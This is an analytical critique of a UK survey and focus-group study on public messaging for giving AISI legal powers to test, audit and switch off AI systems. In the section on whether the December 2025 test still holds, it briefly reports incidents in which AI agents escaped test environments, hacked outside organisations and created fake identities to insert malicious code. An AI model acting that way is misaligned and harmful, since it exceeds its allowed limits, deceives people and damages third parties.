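The speaker starts with railways and water mains, which everyone depends on and expects to be safe and regulated. The speaker then says that large companies want to "bolt risky AI tools" onto the systems that handle wages, pensions and GP appointments, and that such powerful machines harm people when they go wrong. The speaker argues that the government must give AISI "legal powers to test, audit, and, when needed, switch off unsafe systems", and finishes by comparing these systems to public infrastructure, which people build, test and maintain to protect those who rely on it.

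This is an ordinary picture of AI. Listeners probably imagined payroll software or a surgery's booking system, whereas AISI's specialists mainly test the most advanced models. A regulator for pensions software would be closer to the one Parliament's human rights committee wants than to the one ControlAI wants. A listener could rate the message 100 without having a view on whether AISI should be able to stop Google or OpenAI from releasing a new model.

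The speaker also wrongly calls AISI "the independent regulator". Stone summarises the message as a proposal to give AISI "statutory independence", but in the recorded script the speaker asks only for the legal powers. The speaker doesn't tell listeners that ministers can redirect AISI, or that Parliament would have to decide separately to make it independent. Few would have spotted the error, since more than half of respondents had no opinion of AISI.

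Stone advises campaigners to talk about an "independent watchdog" rather than AISI, because people rate independent regulators much more favourably. The dial test provides no evidence for this advice, though it may be good. The speaker named AISI and ratings rose soon afterwards, but nobody heard a version without the name, so the test can't show how naming AISI affected ratings. They might have risen further without it, or the words "independent regulator" might have made listeners more favourable to AISI.

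### How the ratings moved

The average rating was 61.4 at ten seconds, when the speaker had probably just finished talking about the railways and water mains. It fell as the speaker turned to the risks. By 22 seconds it was 52.7 among Alarmed Populists, 53.5 among Disengaged Traditionalists, 54.6 among the Uncertain Middle, 56.2 among Market Optimists and 57.1 among Hopeful Regulators.

Stone interprets the lower scores as sharper concern about the risks. That is plausible, because it would be odd if the people most afraid of AI were the least convinced by a warning about it. But on this interpretation, a low score in the middle of the recording and a high score at the end both mean that the listener agrees with the speaker, so the slider can't consistently measure persuasiveness or support.

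Ratings recovered quickly once the speaker reached the proposal. Between 30 and 42 seconds, they rose by 11 to 18 points in every mindset group, and the gap between the highest and lowest groups shrank from 8.1 points to 2.7. The average finished at 72.2. Market Optimists and Hopeful Regulators both ended on 72.6, and Disengaged Traditionalists, whose ratings had been among the lowest at 22 seconds, ended on 72.1.

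Part of this rise was a recovery from an earlier fall. The average was probably about 55 at 22 seconds and gained roughly 17 points by the end, but more than a third of that gain only returned it to its level at ten seconds. The gap, too, narrowed partly because it had recently widened. The five mindsets whose scores Stone quotes for the 22-second mark were only 4.4 points apart then, so much of the 8.1-point gap had probably opened in the next eight seconds.

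### Whether the named powers caused the rise

Stone attributes the rise to the proposal for a regulator with powers to test, audit and switch off unsafe systems. The timing fits, and the proposal probably helped, but the test was not designed to rule out several other explanations.

One possible explanation for the rise in ratings is that listeners were responding to the sentence after the proposal. If the speaker read the 108-word script at an even pace and finished at about 42 seconds, the words naming the legal powers took up only the first five of the twelve seconds in which ratings rose. The other seven were taken up by the closing sentence, that systems people rely on should protect them, which hardly anyone would dispute. Stone gives a single figure for the rise over all twelve seconds, which doesn't separate the response to the powers from the response to the closing sentence.

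Listeners may also have been relieved to hear any solution after a list of problems. Ratings of a message about workers fell when the speaker described companies replacing staff with AI and recovered when the speaker offered a remedy. Stone thinks they fell because listeners disliked the prospect, not the message. If that is right, the same could have happened here, and listeners might have responded just as warmly to larger fines or more money for existing regulators. Ratings can also rise without a remedy. Stone credits the steepest rise during the message about copyright to a line accusing technology firms of robbery.

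None of the other four speakers mentioned a regulator or a switch-off power, but their messages also finished well above the opening position of 50. The average finished at 68.8 for the workers message, 68.7 for the one promoting innovation and 66.1 for the one about long-term risks. The regulator message finished only about 3 to 6 points above these three, and behind the copyright message. Even the weakest message gained 16 points, nearly three-quarters of the 22 that the regulator message gained.

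A three-point lead is small but probably not due to chance. Assuming, for illustration, that individual ratings had a standard deviation of 25 points (a typical distance from the average), the margin of error on each message's average would be about 1.4 points after allowing for the survey's weighting. The lead could still reflect better writing or the mention of GP appointments rather than a preference for this policy.

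There was also no neutral recording for comparison. All five speakers called for some kind of rules, including the one promoting innovation, and none argued against a regulator. Ratings may tend to rise as a confident speaker finishes an argument. Without a recording on an unrelated subject, or one opposing regulation, it is impossible to say how much of the increase this would explain.

Stone had enough respondents to test the proposal properly. The main difficulty is that everyone who heard the infrastructure argument also heard the same proposal, so the effects of the two can't be separated. Stone could have randomly divided the sample into four groups of about 700 people:

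- The infrastructure argument, followed by a regulator with the three powers.
- The infrastructure argument, followed by more funding for existing regulators.
- A different argument, such as the power of billionaires, followed by the regulator.
- That different argument, followed by the funding.

If ratings rose equally whichever remedy people heard, the regulator's named powers would not explain the increase. Stone's explanation would be far stronger if ratings rose much more for the regulator after both arguments.

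A cheaper way to check how people react to the regulator message alone would be to use the ratings Stone already has from those who heard it first. With five messages in random order, there must be roughly 580 of them. Everyone else had already heard between one and four arguments about AI, most of them critical of the companies or alarming about the technology. Random order stops this from favouring one message over another, but the earlier arguments could still have affected how people rated the regulator message.

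### What people thought once it had finished

The considered scores were much further apart than the final slider positions. The table compares them with each mindset's average rating over the whole recording.

| Mindset | Average while listening | Considered score |
|---|---|---|
| Alarmed Populists | 59 | 79.4 |
| Pragmatic Sceptics | 60 | 77.0 |
| Hopeful Regulators | 61 | 73.0 |
| Disengaged Traditionalists | 59 | 72.1 |
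| Market Optimists | 61 | 69.3 |
| Uncertain Middle | 59 | 60.8 |

Stone uses these two sets of figures to show that ratings shift a lot when people reflect. For most mindsets this exaggerates the effect of reflection, because the average while listening includes the starting rating of 50 and the dip when the recording covered the risks. Comparing the considered scores with the ratings at the end of the recording, when all six mindsets were between 71 and 73, is fairer. On that comparison, Alarmed Populists rose by about seven points and Pragmatic Sceptics by about five. Hopeful Regulators and Disengaged Traditionalists barely moved. Market Optimists fell by three points and the Uncertain Middle by at least ten.

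The mindsets were 2.7 points apart at 42 seconds but 18.6 points apart in the considered scores. Stone strongly emphasises the first figure, but the second is a better guide to opinion because people were judging the whole message rather than reacting to its last few lines. Every mindset still scored the message above 50, which is a favourable result.

The message also seems to have appealed most to people who already agreed with it. Alarmed Populists and Pragmatic Sceptics, who were the most likely to choose strong laws over trusting companies, gave it the two highest considered scores. Market Optimists and the Uncertain Middle, who were the least likely to do so, gave it the two lowest. Such a message is useful to a campaign that wants to rouse its supporters, but the scores aren't evidence that it changed anyone's mind.

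Pragmatic Sceptics may have liked the message simply because nearly all of them wanted strong laws and they rate independent regulators more highly than any other mindset does. Stone suggests instead that they liked it because they tend to describe AI as a kind of animal, which would make the regulator its handler. But only 10% of them used an animal metaphor when asked to explain AI to a friend.

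The score of 79.4 from Alarmed Populists is harder to explain. They have almost no trust in the government on AI and a low opinion of AISI, yet they gave the highest score to a message asking the government to give AISI more power. They are very unlikely to have been expressing confidence in either. They may have been agreeing with the attack on large companies, or they may like the idea of switching AI off and not care much who does it. Stone also argues that "rational, technocratic messaging" fails with this group, which is hard to reconcile with its enthusiasm for a message about testing, auditing and maintaining infrastructure.

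### Why a score of 72.7 does not mean 72.7% support

The regulator message's overall considered score in Stone's results was 72.7, which is an average rating of how persuasive the recording was. Its closeness to the 74% of people who told ControlAI's pollsters in January 2025 that they supported making AISI a regulator is a coincidence, because that figure measures support for a policy. A supporter of the regulator might find the recording clumsy and give it 40, while an opponent might think it was well argued and give it 70.

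An average also doesn't show how opinion is spread, which would matter to a minister deciding whether to spend time on a bill. A score of 72.7 could mean that nearly everyone was mildly favourable and rated the message at about 73. It could also mean that about 45% were enthusiastic and gave it 100, while the other 55% were neutral and gave it 50.

Stone could have tested whether the message increases support by asking a random half of the sample about the regulator before they heard the recording and the other half afterwards. The difference in support between the two halves would show how many people the message had persuaded. That difference could be close to zero even for a message with a very high score, if most of the people who liked it already wanted the policy.

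### The two published overall scores

Stone gives the regulator message two different overall scores. The score is 72.7 in the chart of considered scores and in two other passages, but the discussion of the focus groups gives a "70.4 topline". Diffusion's web edition repeats both figures without explaining the difference.

The correct figure is almost certainly 72.7, because averaging the mindsets' considered scores, weighted by their shares of the population, gives exactly that. The other figure, 70.4, is the overall score of the message about long-term risks, and the same calculation reproduces it from that message's scores. Stone probably copied it from the wrong row. Leaving out the weighting doesn't explain the error, because a simple average of the six scores is 71.9.

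The slip affects the ranking. At 72.7, the regulator message ranks second of the five, behind the message on copyright and half a point ahead of the one on workers, a lead too small to mean much. At 70.4, it would have tied for third with the message on long-term risks.

### What the focus groups said about it

Stone says the focus groups, held in April 2026, "show why" the message did well. The groups can suggest reasons, but their participants were recruited separately from the survey and spoke four months later. Stone also moderated the five groups and analysed what people said, though an AI model made a second pass to check the coding. Only the copyright message was a fixed part of every session, so the comments on the regulator are best read as examples.

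According to Stone, people in the non-expert groups asked, in their own words, for the same thing as the recorded speaker. The quotations only partly support this. Margaret, a retiree (all names are pseudonyms), came closest. She didn't think the government could regulate anything by itself, but wanted it to bring in experts and "give them the power to act for us", which is quite close to asking for an expert body with legal powers.

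Two other participants asked for something different. Gary wanted government-enforced labels on AI-generated images, like the warnings on cigarette packets. Enforcing a labelling law would not require the power to test models or switch them off. Stone elsewhere describes Gary as a case reviewer for a medical regulator, so he is not a typical member of the public. Christine, who used ChatGPT to help with advocacy on special educational needs, wanted decision-makers who understood how sensitive people's data can be. An existing regulator with better-trained staff might satisfy her. Stone notes that none of the three mentioned auditing systems or switching them off, but still concludes that they "were asking for the same thing". That conclusion goes beyond what they said.

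The professional groups were closer to the recorded proposal. Rory, who runs a children's mental health service in NHS Scotland, said that the message used the language of his work and that treating AI as infrastructure, like plumbing, was "exactly right". He called the power to switch off systems "what's missing at the moment". This is some evidence that people like the power itself, and not only the complaint about companies. But clinicians already work under regulators who can suspend a doctor or close a service, so the idea may seem more natural to him than to most listeners.

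Deepak, a senior engineer at a technology firm, accepted the aim but called "audit" a category error. He wanted the law to follow aviation safety rather than financial auditing, by requiring specific tests and public reports of incidents and letting the regulator order a system's withdrawal "following verified harm". He has a point about the word, because financial auditors check accounts against established standards, and there are few settled standards for judging whether an AI model is safe. A power to "audit" could therefore mean almost anything until somebody specifies the tests. Public incident reports would also partly serve the purpose of an audit, because outsiders would learn about failures that a company might prefer to keep quiet.

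Deepak's version of the switch-off power is much weaker than the one in the recording, because the regulator could not act on alarming test results until somebody had been hurt. His comparison with aviation supports a stronger power, since aviation regulators must approve a new type of airliner before it carries any passengers.

Stone plays down such objections as "hair-splitting by the technical experts". That may be fair when measuring the appeal of a recording, but whether the regulator could act on test results or only after harm would be one of the most important choices for an MP drafting a bill. The scores don't show which power listeners preferred, because "switch off unsafe systems" could describe either.

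## Which other justifications raise or lower support

Campaigners also want AI controlled because it might escape human control, take people's jobs, or make a few billionaires richer and more powerful. The other four recordings Stone tested made arguments like these, but none of the speakers asked for a regulator. The ratings therefore show which arguments people liked, not which would win support for a body that can test, audit and switch off AI systems.

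| Message | What the speaker wanted | Rating at ten seconds | Considered score | Highest score by mindset | Lowest score by mindset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright | AI companies to get creators' consent and pay them | 61.8 | 75.4 | Alarmed Populists, 83.6 | Uncertain Middle, 66.0 |
| Workers | "A seat at the table" for workers and unions | 61.9 | 72.2 | Alarmed Populists, 79.4 | Uncertain Middle, 63.8 |
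| Long-term | Safeguards that keep AI under human control | 53.9 | 70.4 | Alarmed Populists, 76.7 | Uncertain Middle, 62.9 |
| Innovation | Growth, with "clear, risk-based rules" | 62.5 | 67.1 | Market Optimists, 75.4 | Uncertain Middle, 59.6 |

The regulator message came second overall, with a considered score of 72.7. It came first in only one mindset, the Hopeful Regulators, who preferred it to the copyright message by less than a point. The Uncertain Middle, whose support a campaign would most need to win, liked only the innovation message less.

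Stone concludes that messages succeed when they name a specific actor, a concrete harm and a clear remedy, and calls this the "single strongest predictor" of their performance. Five recordings are far too few to establish that, especially since they also differ in subject, tone and policy. The speaker in the long-term message blamed nobody, yet it scored less than two points below the workers message, whose speaker attacked "global corporations".

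### Catastrophic risk

The long-term speaker warned that AI could surpass human intelligence, design bioweapons or trigger systems beyond anyone's control, and said the government must build safeguards while people can still step in. The average rating was 53.9 at ten seconds and 66.1 at the end, the lowest of the five messages at both points. Stone calls this "the argument people do not engage with" and thinks it interests people who already follow AI but largely fails to reach others.

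The considered scores don't support that. Alarmed Populists gave the message 77. Disengaged Traditionalists, most of whom have never used an AI tool, gave it 71, slightly more than Hopeful Regulators (70) or Market Optimists (68).

Stone takes low slider ratings during the frightening passages of the regulator and workers messages as a sign of concern, but takes Alarmed Populists' low ratings of the long-term message as a sign that they were less concerned, although 97% of them worry about AI's future.

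Part of the message's weakness may come from its first sentence. The other four speakers began with things people like, such as railways, artists, working people and faster NHS care, while this one began with a powerful technology reshaping everyone's lives. The message was 7.5 points behind the regulator message at ten seconds and 6.1 behind at the end, so the gap did not widen after the opening. A speaker who started with something more appealing might have finished much closer to the regulator message.

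Stone adds that the average fell to 49.7 after the recording ended, and interprets this as brief net disagreement. That interpretation is hard to reconcile with the same people's considered score of 70.4. They may just have been moving the slider when there was nothing left to rate.

The focus groups give Stone better support. In one session, Kirstie called talk of losing control "scaremongering" and compared it to the worries before the year 2000. Freya thought people could simply "pull the plug out and it's gone". Her answer assumes that somebody has the power to do so, but campaigners say no British body has that power over these systems. Someone like Freya might see no need for a regulator, or might support one after learning that the government has no general power to switch a model off.

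Earlier polls suggest that people rarely think of catastrophe first, though many take it seriously when asked. YouGov's *Public attitudes on artificial intelligence tend to be neutral to pessimistic* reported that in November 2023, 18% of Britons said their first thought about AI concerned humanity's survival, while 50% thought first of its effects on everyday life, such as jobs. A month earlier, *AI Safety Paper* (Dupont, 2023) published polling by the research firm Public First in which 48% agreed with a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority and 12% disagreed. The paper also argued for a government-backed AI safety institute, and the statement came from AI experts and company leaders, whose names might have swayed respondents if they saw them.

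By December 2025, catastrophic risks worried people about as much as some everyday ones. In Stone's survey, 53% were extremely or very concerned that AI might take control of nuclear weapons, 52% that it might create bioweapons, and 55% that it might replace low-paid jobs. Deepfakes worried far more people (77%), which may explain why extinction seems remote in a focus group even though many participants would say in a survey that it concerned them.

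The closest evidence on whether fear of catastrophe raises support for a regulator comes from a January 2025 ControlAI poll on specific policies. In it, 74% supported making AISI a regulator and 73% supported halting the quick development of superintelligence. Three-quarters would prohibit AI that could break out of its environment, 63% AI that could repeatedly improve itself, and 60% AI that is smarter than humans.

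Support was 15 points lower for banning AI smarter than humans than for banning an obviously alarming ability. The 73% also looks less radical beside the 60%, because any superintelligence would be smarter than humans. If the question used the word "quick", as ControlAI's summary does, some people may have objected only to the speed of development.

These majorities show that fear of losing control is compatible with wide support for prohibition, which goes further than regulation, but they don't show that the fear creates support for a regulator. To test that, ControlAI would have needed to ask a random half of its sample about AISI without mentioning superintelligence, and its summary reports no such comparison.

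### Whether a test from December 2025 still holds

Stone's listeners heard about uncontrollable AI as a prediction, but by the following summer it was in the news. *Brits fear AI is slipping out of human control* (Koopman, 2026) lists the incidents that companies and AISI had disclosed by 12 August. An OpenAI agent had escaped a test environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. Anthropic's Claude models had broken into three outside organisations during internal tests, and a Meta model had exploited a weakness at another company. Researchers had relaxed the models' safeguards, so the incidents did not show how often ordinary products would behave this way.

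In the City AM/Freshwater Strategy poll that Koopman reports, 85% of UK voters were concerned about AI systems acting beyond the limits people set, and 13% were unconcerned. Of all voters, 43% were "very concerned". Comparing this poll with Stone's earlier survey, in which 69% were concerned about AI's future, does not show how much worry had grown, because Stone made people choose between concern and excitement, while Freshwater asked about a specific danger that few people would welcome.

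Two other pollsters reported rising anxiety that September. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* appeared after a week of public warnings about the technology, and Ipsos (2026) found that British anxiety about technology was at a record level. The direction of this change fits Dupont's 2023 prediction that alarm could rise very rapidly once the dangers became more concrete.

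A message about long-term risks would probably do better if recorded now than it did in December 2025, especially if the speaker described a real incident. Stone advises campaigners to tie long-term risks to examples from people's present lives. The hacking cases would have been ideal, but they came too late for the survey and the April focus groups. Campaigners should not cite the December ratings as proof that the public won't listen to warnings about losing control of AI.

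More worry would not necessarily increase support for a regulator by much. In Stone's forced-choice question, 78% already preferred giving the government powers over risky AI to trusting the companies, which left limited room for an increase. The incidents might instead make existing supporters care more, which could matter more to ministers.

Incidents could also change people's minds about who should oversee AI. In one, Anthropic and OpenAI models created fake identities and tried to insert malicious code into real software projects during a test run by AISI, according to its October 2026 account, "Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident". Some people may credit the institute with finding the problem, while others may ask why its test reached outsiders. None of these polls measured which reaction was more common.

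Worry about catastrophe could also become more partisan in Britain, as it has in the United States. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that between 2023 and 2026 concern rose from 42% to 61% among American liberals but went from 45% to 44% among conservatives. A new British test should therefore report results by party as well as by mindset.

### Economic growth

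The innovation speaker promised faster NHS care, more productive workplaces and thriving small businesses. The speaker also wanted less red tape, with "clear, risk-based" rules only for the most serious threats. The message is about AI rules in general and leans towards light ones. Someone who wants a powerful regulator could still have rated it highly for its promise of faster NHS care.

It scored highest of the five messages after ten seconds, at 62.5, and the mindsets' scores were within about two points of each other. Their considered scores differed more, with Market Optimists giving it 75 and Alarmed Populists 61. Stone says that support "collapses on reflection" and that the message became the most polarising of the five.

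Neither description fits the figures. The overall average fell by less than two points, from 68.7 at the end of the recording to 67.1 in the considered scores. The gap between the highest and lowest mindsets was 15.8 points, smaller than the 18.6 for the regulator message and the 17.6 for the copyright message. Green voters gave the innovation message 59.3, well above the 50 that Stone treats as neutral, although Stone also writes that they "actively disliked" it.

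However, the growth message appealed to different people than the other messages did. Market Optimists liked it best, and it was the only message that Conservative voters (71.5) liked more than Labour voters (69.1). Men gave it 69.3 and women 65.0. Relying on growth alone would probably please the people least interested in strong laws and risk annoying those most interested in them.

Stone uses the result to question the Tony Blair Institute's advice to talk about practical benefits. But the speaker who described those benefits also called for a "pro-innovation approach" and less red tape, so Alarmed Populists may have liked the faster NHS care and objected to the rest.

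Growth did badly as an argument against regulation. Only 10% of Stone's respondents chose to trust the companies when the reason given was that bureaucracy would otherwise slow innovation. Parker's argument that clear rules would help hospitals and police forces adopt AI may be more useful to campaigners, because it offers Market Optimists a reason to want a regulator, but Stone did not test it. A fair test would need to use the same growth argument to support a regulator in one version and lighter rules in the other.

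### Creators, workers and children

The copyright message scored highest of the five. The speaker accused US technology firms "led by billionaires" of taking creative work without permission or payment, and asked the government to make them get consent and pay. This combines creators' rights with two other justifications, corporate power and dependence on America, so listeners who cared little about authors' royalties may have responded to the mention of billionaires.

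The score also shows the risk of treating a popular message as a popular policy. Stone calls copyright protection the most widely supported policy in the study. The copyright recording did come first, but in the forced choices 78% preferred government powers to investigate, audit and halt risky systems, compared with 70% who preferred tighter copyright rules.

The connection between protecting creators' copyright and setting up an AI regulator is fairly weak. Parliament could require consent and payment without creating a regulator, and copyright owners could enforce the law in court. However, a novelist can't easily find out whether a company used a particular book to train a model. An auditor with access to training records could, so creators have a reason to support the audit power. They have less reason to care about the power to switch systems off.

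In Stone's survey, 74% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs. King's College London's *Public have more fear than hope on AI and future of work* (2026) found that seven in ten people were worried about AI's economic effects and six in ten expected it to eliminate more jobs than it created. The polling firm Opinium carried out the King's fieldwork between 16 and 22 April 2026.

Horton (2026) reports in *Fear outweighs optimism as Britons brace for AI-driven job disruption* that the study also found strong support for tighter regulation and government-backed retraining. "Regulation" here could mean limits on redundancies or a duty to consult unions. A body that tests models for safety could find that a model works well and still have no power to save the jobs the model replaces.

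Support can be much lower for a more specific remedy. YouGov found that 47% would support a tax on work done by AI and 20% would oppose it. About a third took neither side, although the tax addresses a problem that most people expect.

The workers speaker praised the people who built the UK "on the factory floor, on the docks, and on the high street", then accused companies of replacing their successors and sending the profits abroad. Five of the nine participants in two focus groups of professionals objected to that opening. Farah, who works on digital inclusion for Birmingham's council, said it was written "about us" rather than for them. Flora, an employment lawyer, suggested naming people in call centres, hospitals, warehouses and classrooms instead.

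The survey gives little support to that advice, though it may still be sensible. Stone points out that Alarmed Populists scored the workers message at 79.4 and Hopeful Regulators at 69.6, and treats this as evidence that the opening divides people. But the same two mindsets were about 11 points apart on the copyright message, which had no such opening. Pragmatic Sceptics, who lean towards the Greens and might be expected to dislike patriotic nostalgia, gave the workers message 76.6.

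The proposed regulator could do more about unfair treatment at work than about job losses. Dionne, a jobseeker in another group, believed that software had rejected an application before it was complete. An auditor could check whether a hiring system does this, or whether it rejects some groups unfairly. The appeal of this argument might vary with people's politics, though. NatCen found that people with left-wing or libertarian views cared more about whether AI tools were fair and accurate than people with right-wing or authoritarian views did.

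A recording about children's safety might have been more persuasive than any of these, but Stone did not test one. In the forced choices, 67% wanted tighter restrictions or a ban on AI tools for children and teenagers. Women were more concerned about children's safety than men, by 65% to 51%. Surprisingly, on a separate Stone measure of worry about children, parents of under-18s (38%) were no more concerned than other people (41%). But ministers can restrict chatbots for children without creating a regulator for all AI, much as they announced a social media ban for under-16s.

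### Corporate power

Stone's headline result on corporate power is that 63.5% would "rein in the unchecked power of billionaires" and 27.1% would rather support business and engineers. The full question, unlike this summary, mentioned AI. It paired a statement that billionaires and wealthy corporations were using technologies "like artificial intelligence" to enrich themselves with one praising those developing such technologies for helping the economy and national security.

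Neither statement mentioned a regulator or a law, but Stone labels the option to rein in billionaires the "regulation framing". People who want a wealth tax, stronger unions or the break-up of large technology companies could all choose that option.

The statement about billionaires had two versions. The wealth version was about billionaires expanding their fortunes at the expense of jobs and wages, and the takeover version was about them using AI to control too many aspects of people's lives and the country.

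| Mindset | Wealth version: rein in / support business | Takeover version: rein in / support business |
|---|---|---|
| Alarmed Populists | 91% / 7% | 85% / 9% |
| Pragmatic Sceptics | 77% / 15% | 81% / 12% |
| Disengaged Traditionalists | 68% / 23% | 66% / 24% |
| Uncertain Middle | 55% / 20% | 55% / 22% |
| Hopeful Regulators | 44% / 52% | 41% / 48% |
| Market Optimists | 31% / 66% | 42% / 55% |

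Stone says that the takeover version did slightly better among the most populist mindsets, but it did six points worse among Alarmed Populists. Its largest lead was 11 points, among Market Optimists, the mindset least hostile to business. If half of each mindset saw each version, the margins of error on these two differences would be about 8 and 13 points, so both could be due to chance. Weighted by each mindset's share of the population, support for reining in billionaires is about 64% with either version.

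Stone strongly recommends this argument because of its results by party. Among Green voters, 90% chose reining in billionaires over supporting business, as did 62% of Labour voters and 55% of Reform voters, while Conservatives split 47% to 49%. Stone calls it the only argument tested that bridges the divide between the Greens and Reform. The margin of error is about six points, so it is likely but not certain that a majority of Reform voters favour reining in billionaires. It is much more certain that more of them favour this than supporting business, because the lead is 21 points.

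Strong laws have broader support than reining in billionaires. Among Hopeful Regulators, 74% chose strong laws over trusting companies, but no more than 44% chose to rein in billionaires. Support falls by a similar amount among Market Optimists. If people in these two groups came to see a regulator as a way of attacking business, some might turn against a policy they now accept. Judging by the mindsets they belong to, Reform supporters probably also back strong laws by a larger majority than they back reining in billionaires, so campaigners don't need to criticise billionaires to reach them.

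Hostility to the rich may also be a poor guide to support for particular policies. In YouGov's poll, Reform voters split 34% to 31% on the AI tax, and 38% of Conservatives supported it, compared with 55–58% of Labour, Liberal Democrat and Green voters. This result concerns a tax rather than a regulator, but it suggests that a voter can resent AI companies and still dislike a measure that would cost those companies money.

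Resentment of AI companies persisted into October 2026, when *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies* (Hale, 2026) reported that three in five Britons weren't fans of the AI giants. A campaign for a regulator can draw on that resentment, but people who dislike the companies still have to decide whether they trust a public body to control them.

### Dependence on America and competition with China

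Stone randomly divided respondents into three groups to see whether naming a foreign country changed their answers. The first group said how important it was for the UK to develop its own AI capabilities. The second answered the same question with the words "rather than relying on technologies from the United States" added, and the third with "before China does". The share answering "extremely" or "very" important was 53% with no country named, 63% with the United States and 55% with China.

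This is a randomised experiment with roughly 925 respondents per version, which gives a margin of error of about 6.5 points on the difference between any two versions. The ten-point American effect is therefore probably real, but the two-point Chinese effect could easily be due to chance.

But the experiment was about building British AI, and a person could favour that while opposing a regulator. A government that invests heavily in a British developer might become less willing to let a regulator switch off that developer's products.

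The chart that Stone labels as showing the importance of "strong laws to regulate AI" almost certainly shows answers to the question about British AI capability instead. Of its 18 figures for the share answering "extremely important", 17 are identical to those for the capability question, and the other differs by one point. Stone's results therefore contain no evidence that naming either country changes support for regulation.

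The effects within mindsets also need caution. Stone reports that mentioning China raised the share of Hopeful Regulators answering "extremely important" from 34% to 49%, and explains that they see competition with China as a reason to build strong institutions. Hopeful Regulators are 12.8% of 2,774 respondents, or about 355 people, so only about 118 saw each version. In a simple random sample, the margin of error on the difference would be

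1.96 × √(0.34 × 0.66 / 118 + 0.49 × 0.51 / 118) ≈ 0.12, or 12 points.

Multiplying by 1.45 to allow for Stone's weighting, as with the other group figures, raises this to about 18 points. The true effect could be anything from a fall of 3 points to a rise of 33, so there may be no effect for Stone's theory about institutions to explain.

The American ending had a clearer effect on Alarmed Populists. The share of them answering "extremely important" rose from 23% to 45%, with a margin of about 14 points by the same calculation.

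The party results are weaker evidence than Stone claims. Stone says that naming the wrong country to the wrong audience "backfires", citing an eight-point fall in support among 2024 Green voters when the question mentioned China. Only about 50 of these voters were asked each version, so the margin of error is more than 25 points. The fall was only three points among the larger group who intended to vote Green when surveyed.

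Answers to other questions confirm that many people dislike depending on America. In a forced choice, respondents favoured the statement that relying on American technology made the UK too dependent on foreign powers over the statement that it kept the country at the cutting edge, by 53 points. Among Hopeful Regulators, 65% viewed AI companies favourably, but only 47% did when Stone described the companies as American. In a focus group, Nisha, the NHS data analyst, said the objection was to a way of using technology and power that happened to be concentrated in California, not to Americans.

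That view could support a British regulator, because an Act of Parliament would give Britain some say over products designed elsewhere. It could equally support buying European software. Dependence also makes the switch-off power harder to use, since a hospital that relies on an American model may have nothing to replace it with. Campaigners who raise the issue would need to explain what happens after the regulator switches the system off.

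Stone claims that messages about dependence on America outperform messages about existential risk, because people who talked about sovereignty in the focus groups were more likely to believe that institutions could act. But Stone tested the dependence argument as an ending to a question about British AI, and the existential risk argument as a recording that people rated with a slider. The ten-point rise for the first therefore cannot be compared with the score of 70.4 for the second.

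### What asking people twice can show

Stone asked people all six forced-choice questions twice, the second time after giving them what Stone calls "AI company favourability information". The protective side's lead was larger the second time on all six questions.

| Forced choice | Protective lead, first answer | Protective lead, second answer | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright | 42 | 52 | 10 |
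| Dependence on America | 42 | 50 | 8 |
| Children's access to AI | 39 | 45 | 6 |
| Government powers over risky AI | 57 | 62 | 5 |
| National digital ID | 18 | 23 | 5 |
| NHS data sharing | 13 | 17 | 4 |

Stone presents these results as A/B tests, but everyone received the information, so there was no comparison group to show how people would have answered the second time without it. Answering again may in itself have made people firmer in their views.

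The published figures are equally consistent with the information causing all of the rise in the lead on government powers, from 57 to 62, or none of it. Stone could have tested this by giving the information to a random half of the sample. If the lead had risen to 62 in both halves, the information would have had no effect, but if it had stayed at 57 in the half not given the information, the information would explain the whole rise.

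Some results suggest that repetition was at least part of the cause. The lead against a national digital ID grew as much as the lead for government powers over AI, although the argument over digital ID is largely about the state tracking people. Fewer people were unsure the second time on all six questions, and the largest drop was on copyright, from 16% to 11%. Stone also asked twice how important it was for a person to oversee decisions that affect others. The largest increase (16 points) was among the Uncertain Middle, the group that started with the most people without a view.

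Trust in important decisions made by AI hardly changed in any mindset, with shifts ranging from a one-point rise to a four-point fall. If the information had seriously damaged people's opinion of AI companies, trust in what those companies build might have fallen further.

The rises are also no larger than some unexplained differences between Stone's charts. The main chart of forced choices shows a 68-point lead for government powers, which is higher than either figure here, and a 7-point lead for keeping NHS data private, which is lower than either.

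Stone may already have the data for a better test. According to the methodology, the survey randomly assigned people to the neutral, American or Chinese version "before re-measuring policy attitudes". If so, Stone could compare the three groups' second answers on government powers. Because assignment was random, a clear difference between the groups would show that talk of America or China changes support for powers to investigate, audit and halt risky AI.

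## Whether support survives costs and competing priorities

Ministers can fairly safely ignore a large majority if few of its members would change their votes over the issue. A voter who wants an AI regulator may still choose a party because of rent or immigration, so a government can delay the regulator another year without losing that person's vote. Most support for regulating AI seems to have been of this kind, at least until the summer of 2026.

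### Where AI ranks among people's concerns

In Diffusion's December 2025 survey, the cost of living (29%) and immigration (23%) ranked highest among the issues that mattered to people, followed by the NHS (17%) and jobs (11%). AI was in the low single digits, which Diffusion calls "effectively non-existent".

The polling firm Ipsos telephones about 1,000 people a month and asks which issues facing Britain are most important, without offering a list. Few people name AI, and this hardly changed between January and August 2026. According to Ipsos' *Issues Index January 2026* (2026), 2% mentioned AI or technology at all. In Ipsos' *Issues Index August 2026* (2026), five people out of 995 (0.5%) named it as the most important issue, compared with 24% for immigration, 16% for the economy, 11% for prices and about 5% for the NHS.

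News can change these figures quickly. Ipsos' *Immigration remains Britain’s biggest issue* (2026) reports that 13% mentioned climate change or the environment that August, five points more than in July, after wildfires across Europe and during a 37-day heatwave in Britain. AI still barely registered, although companies and AISI had disclosed several hacking incidents involving AI by about the same time. Hardly anyone in Britain had felt any effect from those incidents, whereas millions could feel the heatwave. An AI failure that closed a hospital or emptied bank accounts might move the figures more. The poll predates September's public warnings, so AI may rank somewhat higher now.

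Open questions understate how many people care about an issue, because most people name only the first few that come to mind. The Office for National Statistics (ONS) lets people tick as many issues as they like from a list. In its survey from 7 October to 1 November, 90% of 3,520 adults ticked the cost of living and 51% ticked employment (ONS, 2026), whereas only 2% of Ipsos' respondents had named unemployment as the most important issue. More people would probably tick AI on a list than name it unprompted, but the ONS bulletin has no figure for it.

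Parliament passes many laws that few voters think about, so a government can act on AI despite the issue's low salience. Only 10% of Diffusion's respondents would rather trust the companies than give the government powers over risky AI. A bill would therefore probably lose the government few votes. Resistance is more likely to come from AI companies, the US government and ministers hoping for economic growth, and public opinion can't do much to outweigh it while so few people base their vote on the issue.

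### Whether jobs, prices and health care make up for it

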